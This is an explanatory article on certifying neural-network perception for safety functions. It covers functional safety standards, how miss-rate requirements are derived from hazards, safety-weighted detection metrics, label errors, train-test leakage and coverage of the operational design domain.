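# Safety Assurance and Certification of Neural-Network Perception: Training Data, Hardware, Software and Retraining

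## Safety functions, learned perception and the problem of proof

Safety assurance of neural-network perception means showing that a network which detects people, vehicles or obstacles is dependable enough for a task in which a missed detection can injure someone. Developers want to use such networks to stop robots, brake trains and keep cars away from pedestrians. The rules for approving this equipment come from functional safety, the engineering discipline that makes safety functions work correctly or fail safely. Those rules were developed for devices whose behaviour engineers specified before building them, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so several steps of the usual proof no longer work.

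### A robot that must stop

A safety function is a function that prevents injury when it works correctly. For example, a robot arm that lifts gearboxes beside a line where people walk must stop when a person comes near. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor to show what counts as functional safety. A heat sensor that switches the motor off before it burns counts, because it has to respond correctly to an input. Heat-resistant insulation does not, although it guards against the same hazard. By that test, a sensor that halts the robot arm is part of functional safety, but a fence around the robot is not.

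Work starts with a hazard analysis, which identifies what can hurt someone and what has to happen to prevent it. IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Once someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the control circuit must cut the motor's power, apply the brake and stop the blade within one second. The requirement for the robot might be that the arm must stop within half a second once a person comes within two metres.

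A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury would be and how often people come within reach. The result is an integrity level, which sets how reliable the function must be and how rigorously it must be developed. Industrial equipment uses safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the blade's brake needs SIL 2. For a function that is called on frequently or constantly, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Road vehicles use ASIL A to D, machinery also uses performance levels (PL), and aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL). In an example from IEC (2022), a hazard would kill one person every ten years without a safety function. A function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, reduces this to one death in 800 years.

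If a contact in the robot's brake relay welds shut after years of switching, engineers call this a random hardware fault, a physical failure that occurs by chance and can be given an hourly rate. They add up the rates of the parts and install a second relay where the total is too high. If the control program drops the stop command whenever two messages arrive in the same millisecond, it has a systematic fault, which is an error built in during design. The fault recurs every time the triggering condition does, so a second controller running the same program would drop the same command.

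Systematic faults are the reason integrity levels exist. During the 1980s, computers took over safety functions from hardwired circuits. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) describes poorly planned introductions, inadequate safety requirements and weak procedures for validating software. Testing the computer was necessary but not sufficient, and there was no accepted way to calculate the probability that a program would fail. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later traced 34 control-system incidents to their primary causes. According to the breakdown reproduced in IEC's 2022 overview, 44% lay in the specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 20% in changes made after commissioning. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but it shifted attention from worn parts to how people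 specify and build systems.

The IEC responded with IEC 61508, published in parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. The standard covers a system's whole lifecycle, from first concept to scrapping. It sets target failure rates for hardware and requires stricter software development techniques at higher safety integrity levels. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the standard relies on rigorous software development because nobody can measure a program's failure rate the way they can measure a relay's. Other industries derived their own standards from IEC 61508, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which was published in 2011 and revised in 2018.

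Once the requirements are fixed, engineers design the system and verify it, checking at each stage that what they built matches what they specified. They also validate it, checking that the finished function protects people. An assessor who had no part in the development examines the evidence. Where a law or a customer requires it, a certification body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL then issues a certificate for that version of the design.

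### How a perception network comes about

A light curtain, the conventional sensor for such a robot, reacts to anything that breaks its beam, whether a pallet or a person. A camera with a neural network can tell the two apart, so the arm keeps working when only a pallet goes by. To build the network, developers first collect images from places like the one where the robot will work. A human annotator then draws a box around every person in each image and attaches a label.

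The network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets their values. It feeds in an image, compares the boxes the network outputs with those the annotator drew, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as test data. They count how often the network reports a person who is not there and, more important for the robot, how often it fails to report a person who is, which is called a false negative. Once both counts are low enough, they install the network as a frozen model, meaning that its parameters do not change while it is in use. The model then runs on images nobody has labelled.

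Some errors always remain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several causes: gaps in the training images, missing or badly placed bounding boxes, and training that tends to improve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones. A network can also rely on the wrong evidence. One that seemed to distinguish bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

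Developers who learn of such an error can collect more images and retrain the network. Retraining takes place under the developer's control and produces a new version, whose parameters are frozen before release. With learning during use, the parameters keep changing while the robot works, so earlier test results no longer describe the current network. Retraining gives the assessor a fixed network to examine in each version, but it raises the question of how much of the old evidence still holds for the new version.

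### Where the usual proof breaks

The IEC guide requires engineers to determine the safety requirements fully before they design the system. They can do this for the blade, because 5 mm is a length that a switch can measure. The robot's requirement, however, contains the word "person", which nobody has defined in terms of pixels. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, one of the first detailed comparisons of that standard with machine learning, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue that such a definition may be impossible in principle, since people seem to grasp everyday categories through examples as well as rules. They suggest using partial rules where these exist. For instance, a detector can discard any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. That rule removes false alarms but does not help detect people the network misses.

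The training set takes the place of the definition. The National Academies' report states that the training examples are the component's specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. For inputs that fall between these examples, safety depends on the network treating similar inputs similarly, which developers assume but cannot fully check.

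A second assumption is that an assessor can trace each requirement into the design. In a component written in a programming language, whether by people or code generators, someone can point to the lines that compare a distance with two metres and issue the stop command. A trained network has no such lines for "person", only parameters. Khlaaf argues that engineers design how the network learns but not what it learns, so even flawless adherence to a rigorous process gives little assurance about its behaviour. This undermines the central premise of IEC 61508, that good process can substitute for a failure rate nobody could measure. Process still matters for the ordinary software around the network. Khlaaf cites a case in which a coding error involving a "not a number" value caused uncontrolled acceleration.

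Salay and colleagues also estimated how many conventional software techniques still apply to neural networks. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. About 40% of those unit-level techniques, such as a rule against using one variable name for two purposes, have no meaning for a trained network. Others apply unchanged, including boundary-value analysis, which needs only inputs and outputs, and fault injection, which testers can perform on a network by cutting connections or altering weights at random. The percentage depends on the three researchers' own classification and counts every technique equally. A more informative finding is that, among the techniques the standard most strongly recommends, those that still apply belong mostly to the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

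Test coverage shows the mismatch most plainly. Testers of safety software measure which lines and branches their tests have executed, because an unexecuted branch may hide a fault. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code of every neural network in the study but activated at most 34% of any network's neurons, its individual computing units. For the networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the figure was no more than 1.5%. A network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one image executes nearly all the code, but the distinctions that matter are in the parameters.

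Counting activated neurons instead does not solve the problem. Test sets that activate all of them are easy to find, according to the review *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), and a network that has passed one can still fail on trivially altered images. Verification therefore relies on sampling, in which testers run the network on many labelled images and count the errors. This gives an estimate of the error rate that applies only to conditions like those in the sample.

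The last assumption that fails is that the certified product stays unchanged. When a programmer alters one function of a conventional program, an assessor can work out which other parts depend on it and re-examine only those. Retraining a network does not allow this. Salay and colleagues note that a slightly different training set can arbitrarily change a network's internal structure, and that even the same set may produce a different network the second time. The old and new networks may behave alike on most images, but the assessor cannot carry over conclusions drawn from the old one's internal structure.

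Developers also cannot avoid retraining. Electric scooters arrived on the streets after many driving datasets were complete, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a network trained on those datasets would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. The National Academies' report treats a repeated cycle of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining as a requirement for any system in an open environment.

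### Injury without a malfunction

If a worker crouches in shadow to pick up a bolt, a robot's neural network may fail to detect them, and the arm will keep moving. This can happen even when every chip works, the program runs as written, and the parameters are exactly those that training produced, because the network was never good at detecting crouching people in poor light.

Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a limitation of the function that causes a wrong output even though nothing has broken. It fits badly into ISO 26262, which defines functional safety in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a departure from the intended function. *Driving safety forward*, published by the British standards body BSI, explains that this approach assumes a vehicle system is acceptably safe when it performs normally. That is reasonable for a braking circuit, but a camera system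 may perform normally and still miss a child in the street.

IEC 61508 comes somewhat closer, since it counts an incorrect specification among the causes of dangerous failure. But its remedy is to complete the specification before design begins, which is impossible for a category like "person".

The car industry addressed the gap in a separate document. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) appeared that January as a provisional specification. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022, extended its scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what manufacturers must monitor once vehicles are on the road. In the introduction, ISO (2022) names machine learning among the techniques for which the problem matters. It also acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because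 they need different countermeasures. A code review would not have revealed the detector's failure to recognise the crouching worker, but a wider search for situations in which the detector fails might have.

ISO 21448 organises that search around a causal chain. A triggering condition, which is a specific circumstance in a scene, activates a functional insufficiency. The component then produces a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. ISO's example is an emergency braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, add a case in which the wrong output causes no hazard. A network confuses an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop with another sign that gives the same order, so the car still stops. Developers therefore have to judge a network's errors by their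 effect on the machine, because a plain error count will mislead them.

All these judgements hold only within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the robot, these might be one hall, indoor lighting and adults in work clothes. Abrecht and colleagues point out that even this description is coarse, because the combinations of light, colour and texture within it are practically endless.

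*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) checks standards against five known weaknesses of neural networks. Of the two automotive standards, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ISO 21448 covers several, including poor generalisation to new inputs and lack of robustness. The later ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so the makers of the robot or of a driverless train can borrow its concepts but cannot claim conformity with it.

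### What has to be shown

Because the old proof is incomplete, developers and assessors have to build a new one from separate pieces of evidence. For the robot, these pieces are linked in sequence.

| Link | What the developer has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement | Which people the network must detect, where in the ODD, and how rarely it may miss one. The numerical threshold, fixed in advance, is the minimum performance requirement. |
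| Data | The training and test images represent the ODD, and their labels are right. |
| Model | The frozen model exceeds the minimum performance requirement on the test data. |
| Platform | The inference platform, meaning the hardware and software on which the network runs in use, computes the model's outputs correctly and in time. |
| Architecture | Other sensors, or a runtime monitor that checks inputs or outputs and triggers a safe reaction, catch what the network misses, and no common-cause failure defeats them all at once. |
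| Argument | The evidence supports the claim that the robot is acceptably safe in its stated use; the document that sets this out is an assurance case. |
| Operation | The factory still resembles the data, with no distribution shift large enough to undo the test results. |
| Change | A retrained version is safe too, and whoever approved the old one has approved the new one where the law requires it. |

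In aviation, "learning assurance" means the planned steps that show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven development process. It mainly concerns the data and the model. Each link depends on the ones before it. A false-negative rate measured on the test data means little if the images leave out the night shift, and nobody can judge whether the rate is acceptable until a threshold has been derived from the hazard. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the work from at least the data onward, and from the requirement onward if the new images show people in situations that the hazard analysis never considered.

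## Deriving safety requirements for the network

Developers must turn the result of a hazard analysis, such as "the arm must not strike a worker", into a requirement they can test the network against, such as the proportion of images in which it must detect a worker. An assessor must be able to trace each step back to the injury it is meant to prevent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers only the later steps. It assigns the hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle, who then pass safety requirements down to the network's developers.

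### From a collision to a count of missed frames

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS take the first steps in deriving these requirements for a robot arm in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. The arm could strike a worker, so the system-level goal is to make a forceful collision improbable. They assign part of that goal to structural safeguards and require the network to have a "sufficiently low" false-negative rate within the ODD. They define "sufficiently low" as performance level b, which they take to mean less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

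A camera delivers many images a second, so missing an object in a single image is usually harmless. A miss becomes dangerous when the object is close enough to be hit and the network keeps missing it until the machine can no longer stop in time.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) work through the calculation numerically for a self-driving car approaching a stopped one. The moving car travels at 40 km/h and brakes gently, so it has to start braking about 35 m away to stop 4 m short. If the network stops detecting the other car, the vehicle may release the brakes and accelerate. In the worst case they found, the network misses the stopped car for 0.48 seconds, starting 19.65 m away from it. By the end of that time, the vehicle is travelling at about 9.4 m/s and has 15.5 m left, almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop.

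The vehicle's laser scanner produces ten frames a second, so 0.48 seconds is five frames. Between the network and the brakes there is also a tracker, a program that remembers objects from earlier frames and drops one only after nine misses in a row. The network must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames before a crash is possible, out of at most 55 frames in the whole approach. If each miss is independent of the others, the miss rate per frame, *p*, gives the probability of a dangerous approach:

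P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = Σ (k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

A miss rate of 6.7% gives about one dangerous approach in 87,000. At 3%, the same formula gives less than one in a billion. Engineers can also start from an acceptable crash rate and solve the formula for the largest permissible miss rate *p*, which becomes the measurable requirement on the network.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable for typical cars, but a network that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every frame. If it does, the vehicle will hit that car, however low the average miss rate is.

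The error rate allowed for perception also depends on the traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates from recorded highway driving that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can cause the vehicle to fail. The allowed rate of severe perception errors would then be about five times the allowed rate of vehicle failures. The estimate assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold.

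### The BSI use case

BSI published a longer example in January 2025, Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Its network detects traffic signs rather than people, but the derivation has the same steps. The vehicle must recognise a stop sign early enough to halt. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs along those miles gives the permissible probability of missing any one of them.

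Engineers then work out in how many frames the vehicle must detect each sign, which depends on the frame rate and the decision software. The vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking on a bad road determine how far away detection has to begin. Hawkins derives three safety requirements (SR) from this analysis and translates them into two machine learning requirements (MLR).

| Requirement | Published content |
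| --- | --- |
| SR1: missed signs | Correct detection, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 m |
| SR2: false detections | Where no stop sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| SR3: position | Detection within 1.2 m of the sign's true position |
| MLR1: performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
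| MLR2: robustness | MLR1 also holds across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |

Hawkins publishes neither the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles nor a calculation that derives 95% from it, so a reader who follows the reasoning still cannot check whether 95% is enough. The percentage also does not limit how the misses are distributed. A network that misses one stop sign in twenty in every frame, but detects all the others in every frame, could satisfy SR1 while the car drives through the signs it missed. SR2 is ambiguous. It could require the network to be right in more than 99% of empty frames, or only forbid false detections made with more than 99% confidence.

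A limit on runs of misses would close the gap in SR1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in simulation, includes such a limit. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must not miss a pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image. At ten images a second, each sequence covers half a second.

MLR1 combines the three safety requirements into one score. Hawkins asks developers to justify the score's threshold by showing that any box misplaced enough to fail it also breaks the 1.2 m limit. For safety, developers need to show the converse, that any box that breaks the 1.2 m limit also fails the threshold.

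### What average scores hide

A detector gives each box it outputs a confidence value, and developers set the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. If they lower the threshold, the network finds more of the objects (higher recall), but usually a larger share of its boxes are false (lower precision). Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all object classes.

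This calculation gives every object the same weight. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simulated an accident in which the detector misses a car coming from the left that is about to hit the vehicle. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Their own safety score, which weights each object by how necessary it is to perceive and how severe a collision would be, falls from 0.74 to 0.04 in 28 frames. They designed the simulated detector to produce such misses. They report that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios, but a safety requirement has to work in the exceptions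 too.

Several groups have proposed weighted measures of this kind. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) weight each object by its distance, how close its path will come to the vehicle and how soon. Suppose one object on a collision course has weight 1 and nine harmless ones have weight 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the dangerous one has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 47%.

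Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors under 1,500 settings of the weights. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 settings when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when the limit was four metres. The settings can therefore determine which detector ranks first, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi conclude that they must come from the requirements of the application.

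In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a score that penalises drawing a box farther away than the real truck. This error is more dangerous than drawing the box too near, since the vehicle may brake too late. Across simulated drives, the score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP. This is the most direct evidence that a weighted score tracks safety more closely than mAP, although the researchers were testing their own score. They also added a related weighting to the training of a driving network, and its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%.

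Kaul and colleagues express each error as a physical effort, such as the hardest braking a missed object would require. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error. But their method does not account for lanes, and on one dataset about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. They recommend the method for finding failures worth examining and advise against using it for certification.

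The count of 14 missed frames is also a safety-weighted measure, and it is the one best suited to a requirement. A miss counts if it belongs to a pattern that can cause the collision, so nobody has to choose weights. The drawback is that engineers have to repeat the analysis for every hazard.

### What stands in for a definition of "person"

All these measures assume that someone has decided which objects are people. But "person" has no complete definition, so the training examples have to serve as one. A complete definition would have to cover a worker wearing a fire-protection suit, bending down to tie a shoe or disappearing behind a large box. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification.

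Developers can still specify how people vary. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists pose, movement, activity, clothing, lighting, occlusion and pedestrian density. The specification should also give a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving situation.

The ODD sets the bounds on this variation, but developers often leave it implicit in the images they have collected, as Cheng (2023) observes in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*. If images from the night shift are missing, nobody can then tell whether that is a gap in the data or a deliberate exclusion. When the ODD is written down, developers can check the images against it.

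Kurzidem and colleagues divide theirs into environment (such as dust, light and temperature), dynamic elements (people, vehicles and things people carry) and scenery (the layout of the hall, with its shadows and hiding places). Each element has the same fields:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking speed 1,600 mm/s; speed of arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
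| Assumption | The limits apply to all personnel covered by the safety function |

Such limits affect the requirement. For example, the robot must stop within half a second once a person comes within two metres. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so two metres is enough. A worker running at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m and reaches the arm while it is still moving. The factory must therefore ensure that nobody runs there, or the engineers must increase the distance.

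A narrow ODD makes the specification easier to complete, but it also excludes some pedestrians. SMIRK's developers chose ideal conditions: a rural road without other traffic, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. They also limited detection to upright poses, so the requirement does not cover someone who has fallen on the road.

### Whether the number is arbitrary

Any numerical target for a single network is arguably arbitrary, and SMIRK's figures support this view. Its developers require 93% accuracy within 80 m, a threshold they reused from a worked example in AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. Simulation tests later supported the figure, but nobody had derived it from an acceptable rate of injury. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a model.

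Even a carefully derived number depends on other components. If the tracker in the stopped-car example dropped objects after four missed frames instead of nine, the dangerous count would fall from 14 to 9, even with the same network and road.

This dependence is also the best reply to the objection. Engineers divide the vehicle's single target among its components, and they can change the division when the network falls short. They might give the tracker a longer memory, although it would then keep reacting to objects that are no longer there. They might instead add a sensor, lower the speed or narrow the ODD. In the BSI use case, the selected model kept its mAP of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5. According to Hawkins, developers could renegotiate a requirement after such a test, for example a limit on the fog in which the system may operate.

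Kurzidem and colleagues follow the same iterative approach. Their detector missed about a quarter of the people in a deliberately difficult test set, and their remedies include several camera views and a conventional motion detector.

A team could also misuse iteration by lowering the threshold until its network passes. To prevent this, engineers need to keep the vehicle's target fixed and recalculate whether the new shares still meet it. The method of Salay and colleagues makes this practical because developers who replace the network can measure its miss rates again and use the formulas to recalculate the crash rate. The BSI use case has no published calculation of this kind, so an assessor could not tell whether lowering the threshold from 95% to 93% would still keep missed stop signs within the permissible number.

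## Specifying and checking the training data

To meet its threshold, the network needs training images of people as they appear in the robot's surroundings. Mistakes in the training data become systematic faults in the network. Developers also need sound test images and labels to confirm that the network meets the threshold.

### How data faults become systematic faults

Suppose annotators often overlook workers who are half hidden behind a pallet. When the network correctly detects such a worker during training, no labelled box matches the detection, so the training program counts it as a false alarm and adjusts the parameters to make such detections less likely. The network gradually learns to miss half-hidden workers.

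Omissions like this are common. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,497 images with 896 pedestrian labels from KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. Excluding regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled, they found 228 pedestrians without any label and another 156 with badly fitting boxes. Inconsistent labels also harm training. If one annotator labels a forklift driver as a person and another as part of the forklift, the two labels pull the parameters in conflicting directions.

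If the training data omit a condition, the network's behaviour in that condition is unpredictable, because nothing in training pushes the parameters towards the right answer. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving images. At night, the detectors' mAP fell by 50% to 63%. For people alone, it fell by 35% to 49%, and the detector that scored best on clear days found 55% of people in clear daylight but only 36% at night. The figures for people are more reliable than the overall ones, because the night images contain 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and mAP weights all classes equally. Darkness is probably the main cause of the fall, although the night images also come from a different dataset from the clear daytime ones. The fog images come from the same dataset as the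 night images, and overall scores on them fell by at most 3%.

In a spurious correlation, a feature accompanies the right answer in the data but is irrelevant to it. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian certification body TÜV AUSTRIA, gives the example of a network that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of each species come from a different source with its own audio compression, the network may learn to recognise the compression instead of the calls. The robot's network could fail in the same way if one camera took all the images of people and another took all the empty scenes.

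Synthetic images, which developers render in a simulator or generate with another network, can differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, a 2025 paper, tested training a detector with weather images generated by an image-editing network. The detection score for vehicles in fog rose from 0.515 to 0.558, but the score for pedestrians at night fell from 0.222 to 0.173. An edited image may be dark enough but still lack the glare and grain of a real night image.

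Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. If a camera takes ten images a second of a worker who stands still at a bench for ten minutes, it produces 6,000 almost identical images. Training then gives that scene 6,000 times the weight of a scene photographed once.

### The dataset lifecycle

To prevent such faults, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle in which engineers specify, build and check a dataset much as they would any other safety-related part. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes how developers can follow this lifecycle.

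The lifecycle starts with data requirements, which engineers derive from the safety requirements and the ODD. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) emphasises that the link between requirements and data must be traceable in both directions. An assessor can then start from "detect crouching workers" and find the images that support it, or start from a group of images and find out why the developers needed them. ISO/PAS 8800 lists properties that a dataset should have, including completeness (the data cover the ODD and its safety-critical situations) and independence (no information passes between the training and test data).

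Developers then decide how many images to collect in the factory, how many to simulate and how many to make by altering existing ones. They record metadata with every image, such as the time, the lighting and the camera settings, so that they can later count the images from the night shift or find all the images of one worker.

Developers need rules for what annotators should label as a person, and good labels take time. Penquitt and colleagues replaced the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones: whether the object was a real human, and what the human was doing. At least eleven annotators answered each question. Drawing and checking a box this way took about 229 seconds of annotators' time, compared with about 82 seconds for the quickest method. The quickest way of checking boxes introduced several hundred new errors, and the low-quality methods added more errors than they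 removed.

Some checks on training data are trivial. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 annotated images. This is easy to check automatically, but 10,000 images of the same sunny street would pass.

Every later test result should be recorded with the dataset version used, because correcting the labels changes the score. K-Radar, a driving dataset with radar and camera recordings, has gone through several versions. According to *DinoRADE* (2026), version 2.0 added missing labels with an automated program, but parked and oncoming vehicles still often lack them. In about 4,900 of its 35,000 frames, rain, fog or snow completely covers the camera image, so any label there marks a vehicle that is not visible in the image.

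Developers maintain the dataset for as long as the network is in use. They correct labels, add new kinds of objects and remove images that no longer match the factory, partly based on data gathered in operation.

ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four established methods, and the table shows them applied to the robot.

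| Method | How it works | A fault it might reveal in the robot's data | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data | "No" images from the night shift | Slow, and dependent on the experts' judgement |
| Fault tree analysis (FTA) | Engineers work backwards from a known hazard to its causes | The arm hits a crouching worker because few images show people crouching | The hazard has to be known already |
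| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Engineers go through each component or process step and consider how it could fail | Annotators skip people behind pallets | May miss faults that arise from interactions |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Engineers look for unsafe interactions within the whole system | The factory changes its work clothes and nobody tells the data team | Produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

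Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods, with HAZOP and STPA for the broad search at the start and the other two for detailed checks later. They base this advice on the methods' general strengths. They did not test the methods on a dataset with known faults, so their work does not show what share of the faults a team would find.

### What label errors do to the score

Programs can look for missing labels by running a detector over the dataset and listing every detection that has no label. This saves time, but it can reveal a missing label only if the detector finds the person. In the KITTI study, one detector led to 186 of the 330 label errors and another to 260. When the researchers included very small figures, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. The missed errors probably involve people who are hard to see, whom the robot's network is also most likely to miss.

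*Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) examines another approach, comparing the image features of labelled objects. The method reliably found wrong class labels but had difficulty with misplaced boxes. When errors were rare, most of its alarms were false. Such a program therefore helps people decide which labels to review first, but it cannot certify that the labels are right.

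Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how much faulty labels distort test results. They relabelled four public datasets and found that missing labels were the most common error in all four. Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels scored between 65 and 79 points of average precision against those labels, but all three scored about 27 against the corrected ones.

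Much of this drop comes from small, distant objects and from regions that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. The researchers rescored existing detectors without retraining them, so the result concerns measurement and does not show how much a network would improve with better labels. It still matters for safety, because a network that has learned to ignore distant people scores well on test data in which annotators also ignored them.

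Label errors can also make scores too low. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the same three types of detector gained between four and seven points after the correction, probably because some detections counted as false alarms had been real objects. The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same across the datasets. Faulty labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two networks, but developers cannot check whether a network meets an absolute minimum performance requirement without knowing the error rate of their labels.

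### Leakage between training and test data

Test results are also misleading when the network has already seen the test images, or very similar ones. This is called data leakage. In a well-known case, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays used a dataset of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, or between three and four images per patient on average. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the developers first split the images at random, with 80% for training and 20% for evaluation.

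This put the same patients on both sides. If a patient has four images and one of them is in the evaluation set, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

The network memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict the diagnosis. In a later revision, the developers kept each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, and performance fell.

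Driving datasets leak in a similar way, because consecutive video frames are almost identical. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a dataset from Volvo Cars. They trained a detector on five recorded sequences, tested it on two others and obtained an mAP of 0.486. They then replaced some of the training images with copies of test images and trained the detector again.

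| Share of the test images copied into training | mAP on the same test set |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.595 |
| 50% | 0.760 |
| 100% | 0.835 |

At the 10% step, the researchers had copied only 179 images. If the detector had become perfect on those and stayed the same on the rest, a simple average would have risen to about 0.54. The mAP is not a simple average, but it rose above that, which suggests that the detector also improved on neighbouring frames from the same drives.

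Babu and colleagues looked for leaks by comparing images by perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. They found previously unknown leakage in KITTI using a method based on their experiments. But a hash comparison would probably not have caught the X-ray problem, because two X-rays of the same patient can look quite different. Developers need metadata to catch that kind of leak. The makers of the robot should keep all images of any one worker on the same side of the split, and likewise all images from any one recording session.

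Companies do not always have a fixed procedure for detecting data leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. The engineers usually noticed leakage because a result looked odd, and they rarely used a dedicated tool. Machine learning engineers thought of leakage as a mistake in splitting the data, while designers and verification engineers associated it with how well the data represent real driving. Ten people at one company cannot represent the industry, but a team that relies on noticing odd results could easily miss a leak that produces a plausible score.

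### Measuring coverage of the ODD

A dataset can have perfect labels and a clean split and still lack the situation in which the robot hurts someone. To look for such gaps, developers can count which combinations of conditions appear in the images. Suppose they describe the ODD with six attributes: posture, lighting, clothing, distance, viewing angle and how much of the person is hidden. If each attribute has five values, the number of combinations is

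5⁶ = 15,625

Ten images of each would already mean 156,250 images, and a seventh attribute would multiply the total by five.

Pairwise coverage requires fewer images than covering every full combination. Each value of an attribute has to appear at least once with each value of every other attribute. Six attributes with five values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 375 combinations to cover. Since one image covers 15 of them, a carefully chosen set of 25 images can cover all 375. These images represent 0.16% of the 15,625 full combinations.

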